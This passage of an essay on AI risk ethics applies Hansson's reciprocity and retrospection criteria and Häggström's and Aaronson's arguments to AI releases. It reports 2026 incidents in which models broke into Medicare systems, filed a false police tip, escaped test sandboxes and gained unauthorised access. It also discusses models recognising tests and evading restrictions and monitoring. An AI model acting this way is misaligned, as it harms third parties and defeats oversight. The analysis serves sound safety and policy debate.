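| Future people | No | Perhaps greatly | Yes | Yes, and some may never be born |

Thirty-eight per cent of Americans told NORC that they never used AI. If the same share held worldwide, about three billion people would face the risk of catastrophe without using AI. The real number is probably higher, since many people have no internet connection.

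Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, developed a method that uses the three roles and includes a search for ethically problematic combinations of them. Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups*, apply the method to services that process cryptocurrency transactions outside the main blockchain. They object to operators who decide and benefit without being exposed to the risk, and to arrangements that expose people who neither benefit nor have a say. In about 86 per cent of the 129 projects they examined, operators could change the system instantly, leaving users no time to withdraw their money.

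AI companies resemble these operators in the ordinary risks they impose, because they earn money from a product whose failures mostly hurt other people. A catastrophe would kill the developers too, but they would then be like a taxi driver who tries to jump an opening bridge with passengers in the car. The risk to his own life may show that he believes he will make it, but it gives his passengers no reason to accept the risk to theirs. People also could not withdraw from a world that contained a hostile superintelligence.

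### Risks that companies can share and insure

A woman who asks a chatbot about her medicines is in much the same position as a driver, because the system that puts her at risk also benefits her and she can stop using it. She is probably better off than she would be without a chatbot. But if the company could make the chatbot's advice much safer at a reasonable cost, that benefit doesn't excuse the risk, just as the benefits of factories don't excuse a factory owner who refuses to fit filters.

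Non-users have a weaker reason to accept ordinary risks. A pensioner who has never used AI may lose his savings to a fraudster who uses it to imitate his grandson's voice. He may also benefit indirectly, for instance if AI helps his hospital find a tumour sooner. Whether he gains overall depends on how common such frauds are and who covers the losses. If a fund or an insurer returned his savings, the system could well work to his advantage. It would be fairer if the companies that profit from the technology paid for the fund.

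Lost work doesn't fit the criterion as neatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a right against risks of negative impact, such as damage to health or property. A translator whose customers switch to a cheaper machine has suffered neither kind of damage, and we don't usually think competitors wrong one another by offering a lower price. She can still object that other people get the gains while she bears the loss. That is a complaint about equity, which retraining or a tax on the gains could partly address.

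The exchange of risks and benefits can be local. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand discuss small nuclear reactors that private companies might build to power AI data centres. People near such a reactor would be exposed to the risk of an accident, while the electricity might go entirely to the company. An international safety principle currently requires only that nuclear facilities yield an overall benefit. They propose changing it to require that people living nearby get a benefit, in money or in kind, which is close to what the reciprocity criterion requires.

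Ordinary risks could be part of a fair exchange if developers take reasonable precautions and somebody compensates the people who lose. The present system comes closer to this for some risks than for others.

### Häggström's argument about the taxi

Häggström compares the taxi driver at the opening bridge with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5. He notes that nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, and that both the possible good and the number of lives at stake are vastly greater in Altman's case. He thinks these differences give Altman even more reason for restraint, as does Altman's failure to ask the people he may endanger.

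The higher stakes support his argument less clearly. If a passenger has 40 years left, the jump's 1 per cent risk of death shortens her expected life by about five months, in return for five minutes. A successful AI might give each person several extra years of life. Exposing more people multiplies the total at stake, but it doesn't make the bargain worse for any one of them. Whether advanced AI is as bad a bargain as the jump therefore depends on how much each exposed person can expect to gain.

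Häggström doesn't need to settle this, because he puts the burden of proof on developers, who should show convincingly that the risk of catastrophe is small before they release a model. Engineers already accept a similar rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if an aircraft engine may have a serious defect, it is better to delay the flight and find that the engine was fine than to fly with a bad one.

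He argues that the tests companies run cannot meet this burden. No finite number of tests covers every situation a model will face after release. A capable model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. And the testers have to use the model before they know whether it is safe, which is a risk if it is good at manipulating people. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own. OpenAI released the model even though the report said this question needed further research.

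OpenAI also released GPT-5, and no catastrophe followed. That is some evidence about how dangerous models of that kind were, but it doesn't show that the decision to release it was justified, just as a safe crossing doesn't justify an engineer's decision to leave a weak bridge unrepaired.

Delay can also hurt people. In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that campaigners against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s were sure they were saving the world, but made it more dependent on fossil fuels. This is a good reason to count the harm caution can do. It doesn't remove the burden of proof, because we expect an airline to check the engine even though passengers lose something when their flight is delayed.

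### The Faust parameter

Häggström doesn't demand that developers reduce the risk to zero. He would ignore a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which is far smaller than his risk of dying whenever he crosses a street. A risk of one in a million is harder to judge. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for one product. But he won't call the risk unacceptable on that ground alone, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

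Häggström also does not base his argument on future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that 10¹⁶ people might yet live on Earth, and counting them would raise the expected loss from 8,000 lives to ten billion. Häggström now considers this an impractical detour, because he thinks a threat to everyone alive today is reason enough to act.

In February 2023 Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of an existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2 per cent.

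In Häggström's version of the bargain, the parameter is the highest probability of extinction one would accept before halting AI development, and Aaronson accepts 2 per cent partly because AI might save us from other dangers. The two versions offer different things to people exposed to the risk. Someone who longs to know what preceded the Big Bang may accept a 2 per cent risk of death to find out, while her neighbour would rather see his children grow up, but both would value protection from nuclear war.

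In either version, the number is what Aaronson would accept for himself. He can risk his own life on the bargain, but his preferences cannot show that it is to anyone else's advantage.

There is also a danger of spending the 2 per cent more than once. Häggström warns that if it is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and the rest. If every release carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, given that the world has survived the earlier ones, the probability of at least one catastrophe after n releases is:

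1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each release carried a 2 per cent risk of human extinction, the total risk would be about 18 per cent after ten releases, 49.7 per cent after 34 and 50.7 per cent after 35, at which point humanity would more probably be extinct than alive. To keep the total risk from 35 equally dangerous releases at 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of only about 0.058 per cent, or roughly 1 in 1,700.

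Real releases would not follow this formula exactly. Most may carry almost no risk, and surviving one can teach us something about the next. But a developer who defends each release separately can still make an unacceptable total risk look acceptable. Aaronson's original bargain avoids this problem because humanity takes the risk only once and gets all the answers in return.

### What do people close to the technology estimate?

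Some readers took Aaronson's 2 per cent to be his estimate of the danger. In a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he did then give a chance of about 2 per cent that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction. He gave a similar or even higher chance that it will play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

Many more recent estimates are higher. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, saying that AI laboratories were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at over 10 per cent (McGreevy, 2026, *Anthropic researcher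 says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*). He considered current risks low and was speaking of a future without proper safeguards (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*).

Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collects most of the other figures in the table.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
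| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years | September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | Catastrophe caused by AI | August 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Catastrophic outcome | 2023 |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | About 20% | Catastrophe caused by AI | Reported September 2026 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | Catastrophe caused by AI | Reported September 2026 |
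| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Catastrophe caused by AI | Reported September 2026 |

Some of these people count only extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or people's loss of control over society. Scribner also reports a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which experts estimated the likelihood of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies carry on as they are. Their estimates ranged from 12.8 per cent for false information to 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities. A catastrophe in the survey's sense could leave most people alive.

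Hinton calls such numbers, including his own, wild guesses, but the criterion doesn't need a precise figure. If people who build AI cannot rule out a risk of 10 per cent, they have not shown that the risk is small. To claim that the exchange is fair anyway, they would have to point to benefits for each exposed person that are large enough to make up for a risk of that size.

### Do the benefits reach everyone?

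Defenders of AI development can point to benefits for people who never use AI. A farmer who has never touched a computer could take a drug that AI helped to discover, buy cheaper tools and live in a country that can afford better schools. Such benefits count under the criterion, just as the food that lorries bring to a pedestrian does.

But the exchange is fair to the farmer only if he gets the benefits. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". An AI catastrophe is hypothetical too, but the farmer is exposed to the risk as soon as a company builds a dangerous system, whereas he gets the drug only if AI finds it, somebody manufactures it and he can afford it. A binding promise of affordable treatment would do more to make the exchange fair than a forecast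 that AI will find new drugs.

The benefits must also come from the system that creates the risk. According to Scribner, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's AI cannot cause humanity to lose control. If today's systems can help find the farmer's drug, he doesn't need to accept the risks of superintelligence to get it. A company that offers him the drug in return for those risks is like the factory owner who counts the town's hospitals as compensation for the fumes. The company can count only the benefits that more powerful systems would add.

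Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that we will all die anyway, and that the only plausible way to prevent this is to develop artificial general intelligence. Decker believes that people now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Unlike an appeal to economic growth, this argument is about each exposed person's own prospects, so it could meet the first part of the criterion.

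Suppose that building AGI now has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone immediately, but otherwise adds a more modest ten years to the life of everyone alive. Waiting ten years would reduce the risk to 1 per cent. The table shows how many years of life three people could expect to gain, compared with never building AGI.

| Person | Build it now | Wait ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child with 70 years left | 2.0 | 9.3 |
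| Adult with 40 years left | 5.0 | 9.6 |
| Old woman with 8 years left | 8.2 | 0 |

If the alternative is never to build AGI, building it now is to everyone's advantage. But this depends on the level of risk. The child gains only if the risk is below 12.5 per cent, a figure within the range that Hinton and Amodei give, while the old woman gains at any risk below about 56 per cent. Cautious people would also want to gain more expected years than they give up, and many would care about their families' survival as much as their own.

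If we could wait, the child would lose more than seven expected years if we didn't, and the old woman would lose more than eight if we did. Comparing expected years cannot settle this conflict fairly, but the right against risk may. The old woman may gamble with her own life, as a patient does when choosing a dangerous operation, but she has no similar right to gamble with the child's. Her claim on developers is that they should wait no longer than safety requires and use safer kinds of AI to look for treatments in the meantime.

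Decker thinks that everyone who would be born in a world without AGI would refuse the bargain, but he sets them aside because even small changes to history affect who is born. That may answer the complaints of people who never exist, but not those of people who are born after AI has taken control from humanity and have to live with the result. Equity requires at least that we leave these people some way to undo what we have done.

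### Could AI make everyone safer?

Aaronson mentions nuclear war, runaway climate change and the collapse of ecosystems as dangers that existed before AI. If AI made such disasters less likely, everybody would benefit, including people who never use it. This defence comes closest to meeting the whole criterion, because the benefit is of the same kind as the risk and reaches the same people.

This argument works only if AI removes more risk than it adds. If other dangers have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and AI halves that chance while adding a 2 per cent risk of its own, the total falls to about 7 per cent. If AI adds a 10 per cent risk, the total rises to between 14 and 15 per cent. AI could therefore make everyone safer if Aaronson's estimate of its danger is right, but would probably make everyone less safe if Hubinger's is.

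Research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for pandemics raises the same problem. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of such work, quotes Hansson's criterion and inserts "and only if", which makes the criterion a necessary condition. On that reading, a laboratory has to show that its research makes people safer, both near the laboratory and far away. It isn't enough to hope that the research will prevent more deaths than an escaped virus would cause.

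The criterion does not consider whether people would die together. An independent 1 per cent risk of death for each of eight billion people would kill about 80 million of them. A 1 per cent risk that everyone dies together gives each person the same chance of death, so the criterion treats the two risks alike if the benefits are the same, even though the second could end human history. Anyone who thinks this makes the second risk worse needs a reason for caution beyond fairness to each exposed person.

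### Does the argument against AI forbid too much?

Decker also answers people who think it wrong to risk other people's lives by pointing out that we do so when we drive to work, and when we talk to someone and give them the flu. Decker concludes that risking others' deaths cannot be wrong in itself, and thinks that critics who argue about the size of the risk have accepted consequentialism.

The first step is correct, but it only rules out an absolute right against risk, which Hansson does not claim. To use driving as a precedent, an AI company would have to show that the people it endangers also benefit and can expect it to take care.

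The second step is a mistake. A consequentialist adds up everyone's gains and losses, whereas Hansson uses the size of a risk to decide whether the exchange is good for each person. One of his seven myths of risk is that decisions should be made by weighing total risks against total benefits. The two approaches can give different answers. For example, some people support AGI because it might help humanity to spread across the galaxy, which could make the total benefit enormous but would do nothing for the farmer. Appeals to national power or world economic growth have the same weakness, unless they come with some account of what each exposed person would get.

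### Would someone else build it anyway?

If one laboratory stops developing AI, others may simply continue. Häggström quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible", and lists this thinking among the reasons companies keep building systems that their own leaders call dangerous. He replies that an explanation is not automatically an excuse. In his view, companies that reason this way and also follow their short-term interests behave like people who always cheat when everyone would do better by cooperating.

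The defence is stronger if the company is more careful than its rivals. If a reckless company left alone would create a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a careful competitor could reduce this to 15 per cent by developing the technology first, the competitor's work gives each exposed person better prospects than they would otherwise have. The competitor can then defend its work by appealing to each person's prospects as well as to the total benefit.

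But a new competitor can also make all developers hurry. If its arrival raised the risk to 25 per cent, everyone would be worse off, however careful the newcomer was. Häggström summarises the industry's history as a series of such arrivals. DeepMind set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity, OpenAI began partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI began out of distrust of OpenAI. Each founder may have been sincere, but the industry ended up with four competitors instead of one.

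The defence also fails for the companies taken together. Each company can say that the others would go ahead without it, but they can't all use that excuse for what they do jointly. Since the criterion applies to a system of risk-taking, we have to ask whether people are better off with this race than with some arrangement that the companies and governments could agree on. If an agreement could have reduced the risk to 5 per cent, it isn't fair to offer people 15 per cent instead of 20.

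A company that defends itself by saying it races only because its rivals do should therefore try to make that defence unnecessary, by supporting limits that would bind them all. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, took a step in that direction on 13 September 2026, when he said "We need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Accepting enforceable limits would be better evidence that the company is racing only because others are, since that is harder than calling for a slower race.

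### Can liability and benefit-sharing make the exchange fair?

Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand would place the main responsibility for nuclear safety on those who both decide to start a dangerous activity and benefit from it. For AI, this would often mean the developer. A law could make developers pay for serious harm even without proof of carelessness, and require them to carry insurance. Insurers would then charge more for riskier systems, giving developers a reason to make them safer. But it may be impossible to prove which company's model a fraudster used, so a fund paid for by the whole industry might compensate more victims.

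Liability cannot work in this way for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue or to pay. Courts could instead charge companies for near misses. If an AI agent caused $1 million of damage, and an investigation found that the company had run a 1 in 1,000 risk of a $100 billion disaster, far more than it could have paid for, a court could add the expected loss of $100 million to the damages. Shared among eight billion people, that money would come to little more than a cent each, so its purpose would be to deter the company rather than to compensate the people it had endangered.

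Benefit-sharing could do more for equity. Under a proposal known as a windfall clause, AI companies would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. A company that earned $1 trillion in a year and gave away a tenth could pay everyone on Earth $12.50. Governments could also tax the profits, or hold shares in AI companies on the public's behalf. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand mention the worry that paying people to accept a risk looks like bribery, and they give benefits in kind as one alternative. For AI, these might include free medical advice or low prices for new drugs in poor countries.

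Such schemes can turn a system that enriches a few people into one that benefits nearly everyone, which may be enough for ordinary risks. They cannot make a large risk of catastrophe acceptable. If people wanted $1 for each one-in-a-million risk of death, a 2 per cent risk would cost $20,000 per person, or $160 trillion in total, which is more than the world earns in a year. Most people would probably want far more, and the money would be useless to them if the catastrophe happened. At the same rate, a one-in-a-million risk would cost $8 billion, which a large AI company could afford.

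## What decision about AI could a developer defend after an accident?

Even if a company could afford to pay everyone in advance, it would still have to explain its decision to the people its system harmed. Under hypothetical retrospection, its managers work out that explanation before they decide. Suppose a company has built an AI model that can use websites and run commands on other computers without supervision, and must decide whether to release it.

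### One release decision

The company has three options. It can release the model to everyone now. It can limit the release to customers it has checked, with constant monitoring and a way to switch the model off within minutes. Or it can delay the release for six months while outsiders test the model.

The release may go well, or the model may cause a moderate accident, such as wiping a clinic's records. It may instead cause a catastrophe that kills a very large number of people or takes control from them. People may also come to harm because they didn't have the model. For example, criminals may shut down a hospital by exploiting a software flaw that the model could have found first, and a patient may die.

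The company's tests found nothing alarming, but it knows that earlier models sometimes worked around restrictions when they couldn't finish a task. The table gives illustrative values of f, the degree to which a choice violates moral requirements. The values apply when there is strong evidence that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever it tried to do.

| Option | It goes well | Moderate accident | Catastrophe | Harm from delay | Largest f |
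| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release now | 3 | 7 | 7 | Cannot happen | 7 |
| Release with limits | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

If the company releases the model now without limits and an accident follows, the clinic's owner can ask why it gave the model access to her records when it knew what earlier models had done. The company can answer that its tests had gone well and that millions of customers were benefiting. But limits would have preserved most of those benefits, so she can reply that the company risked her records to save itself some trouble. After a catastrophe, the company could say that nobody had reason to expect one, but it would still have to admit that it had skipped the limits to save itself trouble.

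A limited release can also lead to an accident, because monitoring sometimes fails. The owner can complain that the company should have noticed sooner. The company's best defence is that it took the precautions its evidence called for, stopped the model quickly and told her immediately. If the hospital was still waiting for access, the company can tell the patient's family that it was checking customers as fast as it could.

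Delay is hardest to defend to that family. The company could say it wanted to be sure, but it already had strong evidence against a catastrophe, and limits would have prevented most smaller accidents. It should therefore release the model with limits.

Suppose the model is far more capable, and the only evidence against a catastrophe comes from tests that the model may have recognised as tests. The values for a catastrophe might rise to 10 for releasing now, 9 for releasing with limits and 3 for delay. After a catastrophe, people could ask why the company trusted its limits to contain a model whose predecessors had got around restrictions. The company could answer only that the limits had worked in testing, but the model may have recognised those tests too. Delay still gets a 3 because the company has to run the model to test it and might lose control of it in its own laboratory.

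The value for harm from delay might fall from 6 to 4, since the company can now tell the patient's family that it had no good evidence that the model was safe for anyone. That would be the largest value for delay, so the company should wait. Its defence would be stronger if its staff had spent the six months using an older, safer model to search hospital software for flaws.

### Two accidents from 2026

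Two real accidents happened while companies were training or testing models, so delaying a release would not have prevented them.

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the figures. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model got into non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, the national health system, where it ran commands and retrieved internal files and credentials. The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

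Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later statement contradicted this.

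On 18 July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. Its instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in a police tip form and claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description.

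According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police first heard of the false tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

Blaming Anthropic for failing to foresee this particular tip would be hindsight bias, but it could have foreseen that random web pages would include real forms and that people would read the answers.

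### Did anyone call the accidents an acceptable cost?

If Hansson is right that expected utility is unstable, we should expect companies not to defend an accident by pointing to the benefits of the policy that led to it. Both companies could have made that defence. OpenAI explained that it sets models such research tasks to make them more useful to people, and it could have added that better models were worth one break-in. Instead, it said that the access "should not have happened". OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also apologises for how the company responded. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, then apologised to members of the Australian parliament.

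Anthropic came slightly closer to a defence. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the false tip and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic thereby plays down the harm, but doesn't claim that other people's gains justified it. It also said it was changing its training, and it turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

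The authorities did not accept that AI's benefits justified the accidents either. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's Sam Altman of his country's "extreme concern", and his government set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone had committed a crime (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). The Philadelphia police said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". After OpenAI's apology, Albanese said that Australia wanted to "seize the benefit whilst mitigating the risks" (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026), but he was talking about future policy, not excusing the breach.

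These responses fit Hansson's prediction but give his argument only modest support. Both companies restricted live internet access afterwards. If they could have done so earlier with little loss, maximising expected utility would also have required it, and a utilitarian manager would also have apologised. A better test would be an accident that a company could have prevented only by giving up something valuable. Vaccine side effects are a similar case, and health authorities defend vaccinating despite them.

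Much of the anger was about what the companies did afterwards. Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to inform his government, which waited 83 days. The Philadelphia police, who waited 81 days, called Anthropic's delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Since hypothetical retrospection covers everything up to the moment of looking back, a developer has to consider such delays when it makes the original decision.

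This can change the result of the worked example. Limited release got a 2 for a moderate accident because the company told the clinic immediately. If the clinic had to wait 12 weeks to hear about it, the value might be 7. Delay, with a largest value of 6, would then be the better choice even for the weaker model, at least until the company could detect and report accidents faster.

### What was the developer justified in believing?

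After a catastrophe, the most important issue would be what the developer had good reason to believe beforehand. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment (harmful aims that their developers did not intend) without the company knowing. It also lists ways the company could be wrong. For example, the models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger.

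In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. They tended to agree, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

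Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

On this evidence, Anthropic's models of July 2026 were closer to the weaker model in the example. If one of them had caused a catastrophe, the company could have pointed out that outside reviewers also thought this unlikely. It could not use the same defence for a much more capable model. It would need good evidence about its safeguards and training, and METR has told it that the evidence in its report is inadequate. Häggström made a similar point about the whole industry in 2025, when he argued that testing seemed to have worked mostly because models were not yet capable enough to challenge it.

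The defence may not hold for much longer. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If AI speeds up AI research, more capable models could arrive before the company has better evidence that they are safe.

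### Can a developer plead ignorance?

Hansson's principle of uncertainty transduction holds that uncertainty tends to give people more moral freedom, but developers don't seem to gain that freedom by staying ignorant. Hansson evaluates a decision by what the agent was "justified in believing", which may differ from what the agent actually believed. A company that thinks its model is harmless only because it has never checked does not have a justified belief.

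Even if the company's belief was reasonable on the evidence it had, it still has to defend its decision not to check, like the company that never tested its chemical. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a month of tests would reveal the danger in four cases out of five. Running the tests, and withholding the model if it fails, would cut the chance of releasing a dangerous model from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Somebody injured by the model can object that the company put her in danger to save a month, even if it didn't know the model was dangerous.

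On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then began to review its own cybersecurity tests, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems.

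That search missed some transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed this in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In all four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the system connected.

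Before July, Anthropic could truthfully have said that it knew of no such incident, although the evidence had been in its records since January. This would have been a poor excuse, because checking whether a test computer is connected to the internet is presumably much easier than searching 481 million transcripts. But Anthropic did eventually search and publish the results. A company that never searched would have found nothing to apologise for, so accepting ignorance as an excuse gives companies a reason not to search.

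Some uncertainty would remain even after a developer had done every reasonable test. Hansson writes that a moral argument based on an estimate of probability is weaker if the estimate is uncertain. A developer who justifies a release by saying that the risk is small is making such an argument, so the remaining uncertainty weakens the case for releasing the model.

It also weakens the argument of a critic who says the risk is 10 per cent. But if people have a right not to be exposed to risk, the critic doesn't need to prove any figure, because the developer has to justify exposing them. The doctor choosing between two drugs has to prescribe something, and either drug is meant to help the patient who bears the risk. A developer, by contrast, can usually wait, and most of the people it endangers are not its customers.

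### Who looks back if nobody survives?

If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to complain about the decision or defend it. Hansson allows an imaginary judge for such cases. This is consistent with hypothetical retrospection, which never requires a real witness because people do all the imagining before they decide.

This judge shares the developer's moral standards and so cannot correct them. A manager who thinks it right to gamble with humanity for a large enough prize will imagine a judge who agrees. Victims and courts might disagree with him after an ordinary accident, and he can take that into account beforehand, but nobody would be left to disagree after human extinction. If he cares only about avoiding blame, he therefore has less reason to fear extinction than a lesser harm, such as a false tip to the police.

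An imaginary judge also makes the exercise less concrete, and Hansson relies on concreteness to make people take risks seriously. But the manager can often look back from an earlier moment. Unless the catastrophe kills everyone at once, there will be hours or days when people know what is happening. He can imagine a nurse asking him during that time why he released a model he could not show to be safe. He might tell her that the risk had seemed small, or that a competitor would have released something similar. If he would be ashamed to give her either answer, he has a reason not to release the model.

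An accident that killed everyone would also leave nobody to learn from it, so developers have to rely on smaller failures, like the breach in Australia, and on arguments they test beforehand to learn how to prevent one. Before a release, a company could write down its best defence for each branch and show it to outside reviewers, who need not share its moral standards.
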